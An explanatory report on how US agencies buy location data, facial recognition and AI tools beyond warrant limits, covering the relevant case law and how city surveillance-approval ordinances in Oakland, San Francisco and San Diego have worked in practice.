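# Using purchasing rules to limit government mass surveillance with AI

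## Why buying data and software escapes the usual limits on government searches

Police forces and federal agencies in the United States buy much of their surveillance capacity from private companies. They subscribe to facial recognition services and license plate reader networks, license software that links sets of records, and buy records of where people's phones have been. These location records come from data brokers, which collect personal data from apps, public records and other companies and sell it or access to it. US intelligence agencies use the term commercially available information (CAI) for data about people that sellers offer to any paying customer, including governments. Agencies have recently also begun to buy language models, AI systems that can read and sort such data in bulk.

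Constitutional limits on police searches developed around officers who enter property, seize things or demand information, and an officer who buys data or software does none of these. The remaining limits come mostly from purchasing rules, set through a city council's vote, a contract clause or an agency's policy on what it may buy.

### The warrant rule and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In criminal investigations, police therefore generally need a warrant before they search. A magistrate who is independent of the investigation must first find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe specifically what officers may search. Emergencies are the best-known exception to the warrant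 requirement.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, including the warrant and probable cause requirements, apply only if what the police did counts as a "search." Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the main test for a search has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

For decades, the Fourth Amendment did not protect a person's records once a business held them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government subpoenaed a suspect's canceled checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court found no search, because the suspect had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy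 in information they give to a third party.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception. Prosecutors investigating a string of armed robberies obtained court orders for Timothy Carpenter's phone location records under the Stored Communications Act, which requires only reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant, a lower standard than probable cause. His wireless carriers produced 12,898 location points, most of them from a span of 127 days. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. The records log each antenna a phone connects to, so they reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers. People also don't really choose to share them, because a phone produces them whenever it is on.

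Roberts called the decision narrow, and it left *Miller* and *Smith* standing. He also mentioned in the opinion, available on FindLaw, that carriers often sell data brokers aggregated location records without identifying information, but he drew no legal conclusion from this.

The Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on the phones inside a virtual boundary at a given time. Google's Location History log recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google gave police data without names on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

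The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Justice Kagan's majority rejected both arguments because even a short window can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or attendance at a political rally, and people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. The vote was six to three, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, agreed with the result for a different reason, that the log was Chatrie's own property. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

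In both cases the government compelled the company to act, using court orders for the carriers and a warrant for Google. Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, a 2026 article in Criminal Legal News, found no court that had squarely decided whether the government conducts a search when it buys comparable data from a broker. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies hold that the warrant requirement covers only records they compel a company to produce, and that purchases need no warrant, court order or subpoena.

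Kagan's wording offers support for both sides. Early in the opinion she wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which fits the agencies' reading. But when she stated the holding at the end, she wrote that they intrude "when they access his Location History", and police who buy data also gain access to it. Resch thinks the second reading is more natural after *Chatrie*, because if compelling a company to hand over two hours of data is a search, it is hard to say that buying months of data is not. The agencies' best answer is that the Fourth Amendment does not govern what a private company collects for its own business, so a broker that already offers its copy to strangers exposes nothing more by selling it to the police.

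Even a ruling against the agencies might change less than it appears to. *Chatrie* concerns location data. In dissent, Justice Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and wrote that the third-party doctrine squarely covers all three. Much of the data brokers sell is similar to these records.

Test cases are also slow to arrive, because defendants usually raise the Fourth Amendment by asking a judge to exclude evidence, and Resch notes that people in these datasets are not told of the purchase and their lawyers often don't know about it either. Even a defendant who wins the Fourth Amendment argument may not benefit much. NC Criminal Law expects Chatrie's conviction to survive because courts admit evidence that officers gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant.

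Statutory law leaves a similar gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but it does not address data brokers, which barely existed when Congress passed it. *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, a brief from the Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns for legislation on the subject, explains that a company barred from selling data to the government can sell it to a broker, which can then sell it to the government.

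### One location record, from app to agency

Suppose someone installs a weather app and lets it read their phone's location. The permission screen is their only chance to refuse, and it names only the app, not anyone who later obtains the data.

The record then leaves the phone by one of two routes. A broker may have paid the app's developer to include a software development kit (SDK), a small piece of code that sends the phone's location to the broker, in some cases even while the app is closed. The developer could refuse the money. The other route is real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills an advertising slot in the milliseconds before the ad appears. The app or its advertising partner sends out a bid request that may include the phone's coordinates, its IP address and its advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to the device. Many companies receive the request,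 and they can keep its contents whether or not they win the auction. On this route, the developer, the auction house, Apple and Google could each withhold the coordinates or the ID.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, has bought such data. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* is based on an internal privacy assessment that the news site obtained through a public records request. heise online's *US border protection used online advertising data for mobile phone surveillance* quotes the assessment's central sentence: "RTB-sourced location data is recorded when an advertisement is served."

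Next comes an aggregator, which buys from many collectors and packages the result. Gravy Analytics, among the largest, claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, that CyberScoop reported. An aggregator could insist on proof that people had agreed, but the FTC alleged that Gravy kept using people's data after learning they had not given informed consent. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel, which sold to government customers, could have made its own inquiries. It relied wholly on Gravy's word, according to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Data Brokers for Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2024). In January 2025 the FTC (2025) finalized an order against both companies, which dealt with sensitive location data such as visits to clinics and places of worship. The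 order was also a refusal, though it came years after the trade began and bound only those two firms.

The agency is the last party able to refuse the purchase. *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026), a slide deck from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, describes how easily agencies can buy data. They use the same contracts as for any off-the-shelf software, often under a vague budget label such as "open source intelligence", and may buy through a vendor that stands between them and the broker. An analyst can then search by place and time. For example, Webloc, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought in 2025, lets its user find the phones in an area over a chosen period and filter them by advertising ID, according to the EFF, another digital-rights group.

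The record still has no name on it, but a phone that spends most nights at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there. Finding out who that is takes one more lookup, a step called re-identification. The EFF reports that ICE, CBP and the FBI have used Venntel's data to identify immigrants whom officers later arrested. The phone's owner, the agency's contracting office or anyone in between might have stopped the record from reaching the agency, but the law gave no judge the chance to do so.

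### How a facial recognition search works

Face-search software raises the same difficulty. An officer starts with a probe photo, often a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers stored for every picture in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by resemblance. These candidates are leads. The person in the probe photo may not be in the database, in which case a system that always returns its nearest matches will return only other people. A human examiner chooses among the candidates, and investigators are supposed to look for independent evidence before they arrest anyone.

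Police can get a face recognition search in several ways. A department can buy software and run it on its own booking photos. It can send a photo of an unknown person to a state agency or the FBI, which keep larger collections; some states include driver's license pictures. It can subscribe to a private service such as Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of images from websites and social media. A detective can also ask a friend in a neighboring department to run the photo, which requires no payment or contract.

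The Supreme Court has not decided whether using face recognition to compare a photo against a database is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Officers have usually obtained that photo lawfully, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Carpenter* that the decision did not call security cameras into question. Buying the software is not a search, and any intrusion happens later, each time an officer runs a query.

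### The case for buying, and the reply

Defenders of these purchases argue that the police should be able to buy the same data that a retailer, a hedge fund or a foreign intelligence service can buy. They add that police use the data to solve cases and that restrictions would put the public at risk. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the Justice Department buys commercially available information and uses it in law enforcement operations.

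The Brennan Center replies that a retailer cannot arrest, deport, tax or imprison anyone, and that the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. It adds that Justice Department rules now limit the export of sensitive data to China, Russia and some other countries. It also says that officers used to get this information with warrants, court orders and subpoenas, and that nobody has shown the old procedure harmed public safety.

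The first reply seems to me enough to answer me-too arguments, but the last is weaker. A warrant requires a suspected crime and some reason to search a particular place, while a subscription lets an analyst browse before either exists. Because this capability is new, records from the years when agencies relied on warrants cannot show what they would lose by giving it up. The agencies know what the purchases have produced, but they have published little that would let outsiders check. The claim that anyone can buy is also too broad. Some brokers build products mainly for government and intelligence clients, as Bowman and Dwyer note, and a member of the public could not simply sign up for them.

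Jake Laperruque, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, has compared the practice to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. A landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's rooms, no matter how much the police pay, but under *Miller* a bank can hand over its own records. The dispute over purchased data is about whether the law should treat a phone's location history like the tenant's rooms or the bank's records, and *Chatrie* moved the law considerably toward the first.

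### The purchasing rules, and how to judge them

Until a court or Congress settles that question, purchasing rules provide most of the limits on government surveillance with bought data and software. The rules differ in who writes them and what event triggers them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Usual trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance ordinance: elected officials must approve a tool | City or county government | An agency wants to acquire a tool or put it to a new use |
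| Ban on a technology | City or state government | An agency buys or uses the technology |
| Contract term | Buyer and seller | The parties sign; after that, each use the term covers |
| Agency buying policy | The agency or its parent department | An official proposes a purchase or classes a dataset as sensitive |
| Law against buying data | State legislature or Congress | An agency pays for a kind of data the law covers |

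Contract terms can loosen limits as well as impose them. A use restriction bars the buyer from certain uses of a product, while an any-lawful-use clause lets the government use it for any purpose the law permits, whatever the seller's own policy. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in 2026 over which of the two their contract should contain. Laws against buying data are the rarest kind of limit. Montana passed the first state version in 2025, and a federal bill has passed the House but not the Senate.

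When a rule applies matters as much as what it prohibits. A rule that applies when an agency acquires a tool may not cover a detective who borrows one from a neighboring agency, or a vendor that adds an AI feature to a subscription the city approved years ago.

Four questions make it possible to compare rules as different as these:

1. Did the rule stop or shrink a purchase or a use? A council that approves every request has a procedure, which may be worth having for other reasons, but the surveillance goes on as before.
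2. Did the agency follow it? Officials can skip a required report or file an empty one.
3. Did anyone find breaches, and punish them? A clean record means little where nobody audits the searches, and a scandal is sometimes evidence that the auditing worked.
4. Did the activity move elsewhere? Displacement occurs when the restricted activity continues through an agency or company that the rule does not bind, as when a city forbids its own police to run face searches and the county runs them instead.

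## City ordinances that require approval before police buy surveillance tools

City purchasing rules ordinarily use a contract's price to determine who must approve it. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the city manager and the purchasing agent could approve contracts of up to $100,000, enough to buy a good deal of surveillance, without asking the elected city commission. In September 2026 the commission changed the policy to require public review of certain surveillance contracts regardless of price, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo City Commission Adopts New Public Review Requirement for Surveillance Technology* (2026).

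Surveillance ordinances require an agency to explain publicly what a tool does, as well as get elected officials' approval. In Oakland, California, an early example, residents organized against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub at the port, and in January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission to advise the council on such purchases. Later that year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a campaign in eleven cities with a model bill that councils could adapt. Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, counted more than 20 jurisdictions with laws of this kind. Austin, Anchorage and Urbana, Illinois, added theirs in 2026, and the city council of Alexandria, Virginia, moved forward with similar rules in November, as Yurrita (2026) reported in *Alexandria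 leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance*.

### One tool, step by step

If Oakland's police want a network of license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and store each plate number with the time and place, they first have to work out whether the city's surveillance ordinance applies. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers software and devices "used, designed, or primarily intended to collect, retain, analyze, process, or share" information "specifically associated with, or capable of being associated with, any individual or group". It lists plate readers as an example. A plate has no name on it, but the ordinance also protects people whose identity plate data can reveal "when combined with any other record", so the police cannot argue that the cameras only record cars. Most of the exclusions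 are for routine equipment, such as office printers, parking ticket devices, medical equipment, and cameras in interview rooms. The police department's case management and dispatch systems are also excluded, unless someone adds a surveillance function to them.

Small differences in wording could determine which tools an ordinance covers. Berkeley's ordinance (City of Berkeley, 2018) uses only the verb "collect" where Oakland's uses five, so a vendor whose product only analyzes records gathered by others could argue that it is not covered, although Berkeley's own list of examples includes facial recognition software. San Diego's definition covers any software or device that "observes, collects, retains, analyzes, processes, or shares information", according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report*. This definition depends on what the tool does, so nobody has to prove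 what its maker intended. Newer ordinances name more technologies explicitly. Urbana's requires approval for new police databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*, and Anchorage's covers AI programs, according to *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026).

Once the ordinance applies, the plate readers go through these steps in Oakland:

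1. City staff notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission before they apply for a grant or invite a vendor's proposal. The chair puts the plan on the agenda for the commission's next meeting.
2. Staff write a surveillance impact report and a draft use policy, and submit both to the commission.
3. The commission reviews them at a public meeting and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff can go to the council without it.
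4. The council votes.
5. If the council approves, the police report on the readers every year.

The early notice in the first step matters because outside money pays for much police technology, and a city that has already won a grant finds it hard to refuse the equipment. Palo Alto's *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018) addresses this problem by requiring a council vote on grant applications, donated equipment and surveillance contracts of any amount.

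In the impact report, the police must explain how the readers work and include the manufacturer's manuals. They must also list where they may put the readers, with crime statistics for those places. They must give the full cost, list every type and source of data, and say whether a vendor will hold the records. They must describe the alternatives they considered and why each was inadequate, and report what happened in other cities that bought the product, including failures and abuses. The report's usefulness depends on who writes it. In an April report to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) on DNA analysis software, the police crime lab listed as safeguards that its samples come from search warrants, other legal means or documented consent, that visitors sign in and have an escort, and that the lab has locks and an alarm.

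The use policy is the binding part. For plate readers, it would specify who may search the records and for what purposes, how long the police keep them, which outside agencies can have them and on what legal standard, and how a criminal defendant can get access. It must also name the staff responsible for compliance and the sanctions for breaking the rules. A council that approves the readers therefore also approves limits on their use, and breaking those limits later is a violation of law.

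The council must consider the commission's advice before it votes, but does not have to follow it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which uses Oakland as a case, reports that the council must also find that the tool's benefits to the community outweigh its costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are protected. The ACLU's model bill adds that the tool's use must not discriminate or have a disparate impact on any group. Council members make these judgments largely on evidence that the police supply.

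The annual report is supposed to correct this over time. It must list every outside body that received the data, the results of internal audits, any violations, the costs, and statistics that help residents judge whether the license plate readers work. The commission then advises the council to continue the use, end it, or change the policy.

The police can skip approval in an emergency if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, but they must report each such use to the commission afterwards. Anyone can sue the city for violating the ordinance. Most cities that allow such lawsuits require the resident to give written notice first, then give the city time to fix the problem. San Francisco has 30 days.

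### Cities that vote and cities that only disclose

In 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York advocacy group, and the law firm Hogan Lovells found 15 local laws in force on the purchase and use of surveillance technology (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021, *New CCOPS on the Beat*). Fourteen required approval from a council or another public body, ten let residents sue, and only four banned the nondisclosure agreements that vendors often ask for. Such agreements can defeat the approval process. Baltimore police could not disclose details of a device that tracked cellphones, even in court, because of an agreement with the federal government.

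Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a simple process in which the police submit their documents and the city council decides. Seattle and San Diego add an advisory board that reviews proposals before the council votes, which makes their process similar to Oakland's. San Francisco also has a board, but the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) lists only city employees as members. Oakland's commission consists of nine volunteers from outside the government, who also hear of a plan before the city seeks funding for it.

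New York is the exception among the 15. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a use policy for each tool and accept public comments, but it doesn't require approval from anyone outside the department. When DeGroff and Cahn wrote, the draft policies were online for comment and the city had scheduled no public meetings. Public embarrassment can still lead the police to give up a tool. In August 2020 they acquired Digidog, a 70-pound robot dog with cameras, and used it about half a dozen times, including in a public housing building. They gave it up the next spring after videos of it spread on social media. Southerland doubts that they would have done so without the 2020 protests against police violence.

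The cities also differ in how they treat tools the police already had when the ordinance passed. Under the ACLU's model bill, departments submit those tools for approval too, and must stop using any that the council has not approved within 180 days. This gives the police a reason to seek approval quickly. In San Francisco, departments can keep using an old tool until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approves or rejects a policy for it, so they can use it indefinitely if the Board never votes.

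San Diego's council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in 2022, and the city later extended its deadline for reviewing its surveillance tools. In July 2023 Mayor Todd Gloria proposed abolishing the deadline, privacy groups proposed a three-year extension instead, and Gloria accepted it (KPBS, 2023). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* reports that Austin's council also extended the time its departments had to write their policies, from 180 days to 270.

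### What the early studies found

DeGroff and Cahn also reviewed minutes and reports from the places with the oldest ordinances. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, published the required documents before both 2019 board meetings at which it approved new technology. Oakland had approved seven tools. Its commission sent back reports that lacked detail, and it challenged the police over a drone flight they had called an emergency. After the commission debated the police department's drone policy at three meetings, the council approved it in December 2020 on the condition that police buy only drones whose capabilities fit the policy and use no city money for them. At the same meeting, the council banned police use of predictive policing software and biometric surveillance, including facial recognition.

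In Cambridge, the second annual report was 62 pages long and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments, including 26 technologies used by the police. Members of a council committee then asked how many gunshots ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, had picked up compared with the number residents phoned in. They also asked which federal agencies could see the data in two police information systems. Without the ordinance, the council might not have known enough to ask these questions.

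The study is evidence that departments produced documents and that some officials read them. It does not count refusals, and it was published before most of the laws had taken full effect. Although S.T.O.P. supports such laws, it wrote that further research would have to establish whether transparency reduces surveillance. It also warned that some cities gave boilerplate answers or made their documents hard to find.

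Southerland, a law professor at New York University, asked more directly whether the laws restrain the police. He studied four cities with advisory bodies, Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, using press reports, public records and interviews with people who run the process. He found real gains in transparency where the police complied, and some opportunities to curtail a tool. He also found that the advisory bodies had little power or capacity, public engagement was weak, and the process tended to put form over substance. Apart from bans on specific technologies, he saw "scant evidence" that the laws had been central in stopping police surveillance.

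His method cannot measure how often a department dropped a plan because it expected a hard hearing. Such cases leave no record, and they might account for much of an approval rule's effect. Still, a claim that the ordinances deter purchases needs examples, and neither study provides a list.

### San Francisco's backlog

The best official evidence comes from San Francisco, which passed its ordinance in 2019. In October 2025, the Controller's Office, the city's auditor, reported that it had tested one technology in each of 11 departments against the approval procedure, and one in each of 12 departments against the annual reporting rule for 2022 and 2023. It picked the departments for convenience, so the results do not give a citywide compliance rate, but the figures on use policies come from the city's full inventory.

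Under the ordinance, before a department starts to buy any information technology, it must certify to the contracting office that it has checked whether the item counts as surveillance technology and whether an approved policy covers it. Departments had to submit policies for their existing tools by December 27, 2019, but the Board adopted its first policy only in July 2021. By August 2024, more than five years after the law passed, it had adopted 53 policies. Another 31 technologies that the city already had in 2019 still had none. The police department had 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

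The city attributed the delays to the pandemic, slow departments, and having only one full-time employee to administer the ordinance. Neighboring San Jose, which had a different system, had four full-time employees and one part-time. These explanations are plausible, but the ordinance also gave nobody a reason to hurry, and no office was responsible for checking compliance. The police, for example, filed four of six reports on emergency uses on time, one 8 days late, and one 45 days late. The auditors could count only the reports that departments had chosen to post.

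All 12 departments filed their annual reports on time, but some left out information that a council could use to decide whether to keep a system. The Fire Department reported only that it had used its drones according to policy, and the homelessness department wrote that its cameras had been effective but gave no data. San Francisco's police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced but nothing about accuracy. San Jose's report for 2023, by contrast, sorted its alerts by outcome. It counted 172 as real gunfire, 64% of the total, and 51 as false. False alerts fell from 42 in the months before early July to 9 in the rest of the year.

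The ordinance also does not fully bind the sheriff and the district attorney. In California they hold county offices, and state law bars cities from interfering with their investigations. Each can exempt technologies from the process by stating in a letter that compliance would obstruct its work. The district attorney has exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, and both lists include facial recognition software. Police therefore need an approved policy to use a GPS tracker, but sheriff's deputies do not. Police could avoid the rules by moving work to the sheriff, though the audit does not report that they have.

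### Oakland's missing audits

Oakland's commission has the strongest formal powers of these bodies, but in September 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the police department and the City Attorney's Office because the police would not give the commission information. Hofer, who also runs the nonprofit Secure Justice, sued as a private citizen. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) called this an unusual move for the chair of a city commission.

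The complaint, Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021), is mostly about plate readers. In its 2016 policy, the department promised audits. When the commission asked for the audits for 2016 through 2018, the police admitted at a February 2021 meeting that they had done none, and promised to start. By September the commission had received none. The policy also required the police to destroy plate records after six months, but in 2019 they began keeping them for two years, on legal advice and without asking the council. They had also given the FBI open access to the records, and they conceded in writing that "current data-sharing practice does not align with limits" in their policy.

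These are one side's allegations, but several rest on statements the police made in response to the commission's questions. The evidence on whether the readers solve crimes is weaker. In 2019 the police told the commission that 147 emails showed successful searches of old plate records, and they later released some of the emails to Hofer. According to the petition, most of the searches in those emails took place within 48 hours of an incident, which weakens the case for keeping records for two years, and only one email showed that the data had helped an investigation. The unreleased emails may contain more evidence.

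The commission could not get the facts it needed and advised the council to bar the police from using plate readers for two years. In May 2021 a council committee voted unanimously to send the matter back and told the police to supply the missing information. The cameras stayed on in the meantime. The petition says the police did not supply the information.

More recent records show both long delays and faster reporting. In November 2025 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) still had before it the 2024 police report on CrimeTracer, a tool for searching police records, which an officer had finished in May. The 2024 report on ShotSpotter, dated August 2025, was on the commission's agenda in February 2026 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). The reports for 2025 came faster, and by April 2026 four of them were on a single agenda (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).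 The commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, so it can easily add to the delay. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* attributes the failings of Oakland's model to this lack of staff to gather information from departments and hold them to account.

Secure Justice sued again in November 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that, in the new petition, the group accuses the police of misleading the council by claiming that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection, although they knew of other vendors. If this is right, the alternatives section of the impact report did not serve its purpose of preventing such claims.

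According to a memo to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025), Berkeley police found in July 2025 that some use of the city's license plate data had broken the rules. They then asked the council for a contract with the same vendor, Flock, for fixed surveillance cameras, and did not mention the problem in the papers they filed under the ordinance. Berkeley's process did slow two later proposals. In May 2026 the council sent the police department's plans for live community video and investigative software to a committee, with a due date of October 22 (City of Berkeley, 2026).

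### When a city says no

San Diego has now refused camera systems twice, the first time without an ordinance and the second time with one. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department presented as a way to track traffic and parking. More than a year passed before the police realized that 3,000 of the lights had cameras, and in 2018 they began to use the footage in investigations. Opponents formed a coalition, and the city turned the cameras off in 2020, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a member of the coalition. A rule that applied only to police purchases would not have covered this case, which is why ordinances also require approval for new uses of equipment.

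The coalition then won the TRUST Ordinance. The city still put up 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers, and the annual report for 2024 showed that they cost almost $5 million and that their data was shared with agencies including the Secret Service, according to Tamrat in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. Three privacy advocates sued, claiming that the police had invoked the emergency exemption at the Pride parade and Comic-Con without an imminent threat, according to Castanares in *Lawsuit Claims SD Violated Surveillance Policy*. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to stop using the plate readers. By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access.

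It is unclear how much of this San Diego's ordinance accomplished. The annual reports put facts on the record that campaigners could use. But several council members changed their positions around the time it also came to light that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Fear of the federal immigration crackdown had also changed how residents saw the cameras. Austin acted in the opposite order, deciding to end its contract with Flock in June 2025 and enacting its approval ordinance the following April, according to Community Impact's *Austin adopts stricter oversight of city surveillance technology use*. In these cities, organized opposition came first and produced both the refusals and the ordinances.

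| Place | Approved or in use | Refused, ended or restricted | Late, missing or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland | Seven tools by the end of 2020 | Conditions on drones; council committee sent back the advice to halt plate readers for two years | No plate reader audits for 2016 to 2018; two reports for 2024 pending well into the next cycle |
| San Francisco | 53 policies by August 2024 | None that the Controller mentions | 31 older tools without a policy; two of six emergency reports late |
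| BART | New tools at two board meetings in 2019 | None in the 2021 study | None in the 2021 study |
| Cambridge | 26 police tools, under council review in late 2020 | None in the 2021 study | None in the 2021 study |
| Berkeley | Plate readers | Two police proposals sent to committee in May 2026 | Filing omitted a known possible violation |
| San Diego | 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers | Council ended the plate readers in November 2026 | Review deadline moved back three years |
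| New York | Police decide alone | No power to refuse; police withdrew Digidog after an outcry | Not known |

### How San Francisco loosened its ordinance

In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which removed several police tools from the approval process. The police no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drones use facial recognition. The police chief alone can authorize new public surveillance cameras.

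The broadest change lets the police try out any other new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and keep using it until the Board approves or rejects that policy. The same rule already applied to existing tools, and the 31 technologies without a policy show how long such use can continue. Refusal also becomes harder, because the Board would be taking away a tool that officers have used for a year or more rather than declining to buy it.

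In December 2024 the Board relaxed the rules for all departments. It replaced the annual report on each technology with one combined report every two years, and it ended the requirement that the Committee on Information Technology, the body that ran the process, receive the impact reports and draft the policies. The San Francisco Controller's Office instead recommended a system like San Jose's, in which low-risk tools need little review and only high-risk ones go to the council. Under San Francisco's rules, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same steps as a drone that can recognize faces. The Board rejected the recommendation, answering that the committee already based its work on risk in practice and that the city treated every surveillance technology as having risk.

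Enforcement by lawsuit has been slow. In June 2023 Secure Justice notified San Francisco's police that they had failed to submit policies on time, and it began legal action in July 2024, long after the city's 30 days to fix the problem had run out. 48 hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* reports 42 alleged failures to give notice and says the suit also accuses the police of sending face searches to outside agencies.

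### The police case

Police departments reasonably complain about delay. In San Francisco, a new tool needed an impact report, a draft policy, 30 days of public posting and two votes of the Board, and one employee supported the whole process. Proposition E addressed that complaint, and the Controller's auditors agreed that the ordinance was burdensome. Oakland's council partly accepted the complaint in 2021, when it exempted routine records systems and said that staff should not have to seek approval repeatedly for a technology with an approved policy.

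A second complaint, from San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney, is that the required documents would give criminals insight into investigations and help them avoid detection. This objection has some merit for covert trackers but very little for cameras on poles. The auditors answered that the city could keep sensitive details confidential and still require a policy.

These ordinances can also lead a city to give up tools that work. San Diego's first streetlight cameras helped police investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. They also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and the footage later helped convict the deputy. A city that turns off its cameras will lose some evidence of this kind, which harms the victims of those crimes.

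Delay, at least, has hindered the police less than the complaint suggests. San Francisco police kept using the 22 tools that had no policy, and every ordinance described here that requires approval has an exception for emergencies or lets police keep using existing tools. In Oakland, the police could have answered doubts about their plate readers by producing the 147 emails. The annual report is meant to let a department show its results, so a department with good results has good reason to fill it in properly, as San Jose's did.

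The paperwork burden also depends partly on how an ordinance is designed. San Jose reserves its full procedure for uses that identify people without much notice or consent in order to punish them. It can examine those uses closely because it does not send every sensor to the council. In 2023, its privacy office checked the access logs for the police department's plate readers and gunshot detectors, while Oakland's commission had asked for years and obtained less. The weakness is that the office sorting tools by risk is part of the same city government, and a wrong label would keep a tool from reaching the council.

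### The objection that approval legitimizes surveillance

Critics on the other side think the ordinances help the police. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that the approval procedure is a checklist, and that once a department has completed it, officials can tell protesters the community has already had its say. On this view, an ordinance may leave a city with more surveillance, and less opposition to it, than it would otherwise have had.

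Southerland, who also wants abolition, takes the objection seriously and supports it with history. Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, after a backlash that had nearly outlawed wiretapping. The law limited wiretaps to a list of crimes and required a warrant, proof that other methods had failed or were too dangerous, and notice to the target. Over the following decades, wiretapping increased and Congress lengthened the list. Southerland also points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears only the government's side and approved 99.97% of applications from 1979 to 2012.

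The court's approval rate is weaker evidence than the wiretap history, because agencies may learn what the court will accept and file only those requests. Similarly, 53 approvals in San Francisco do not establish that the Board approved everything without scrutiny, since the policies may have improved while staff were drafting them. A full comparison of the drafts with the final texts would be one way to find out.

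Cambridge's police reported 26 surveillance technologies and San Francisco's had dozens, many of them acquired before any council had a say. A council vote can make a tool already in use look legitimate, but the police would have had the tool without the vote. The objection that approval legitimizes surveillance is stronger for new purchases, where a council's approval can settle a controversy that might otherwise have stopped the sale, as the outcry over Digidog did in New York.

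Southerland's answer is to use the laws to win stronger limits over time. He would give the advisory role to institutions whose interests lie with the people the police watch most, amend the laws where they are weak, and use the reports in campaigns. San Diego is the best evidence so far for his approach. The coalition that had pushed for the TRUST Ordinance stayed together after the city had a procedure, and four years later it persuaded the council to shut off the plate readers.

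## Bans on police use of facial recognition

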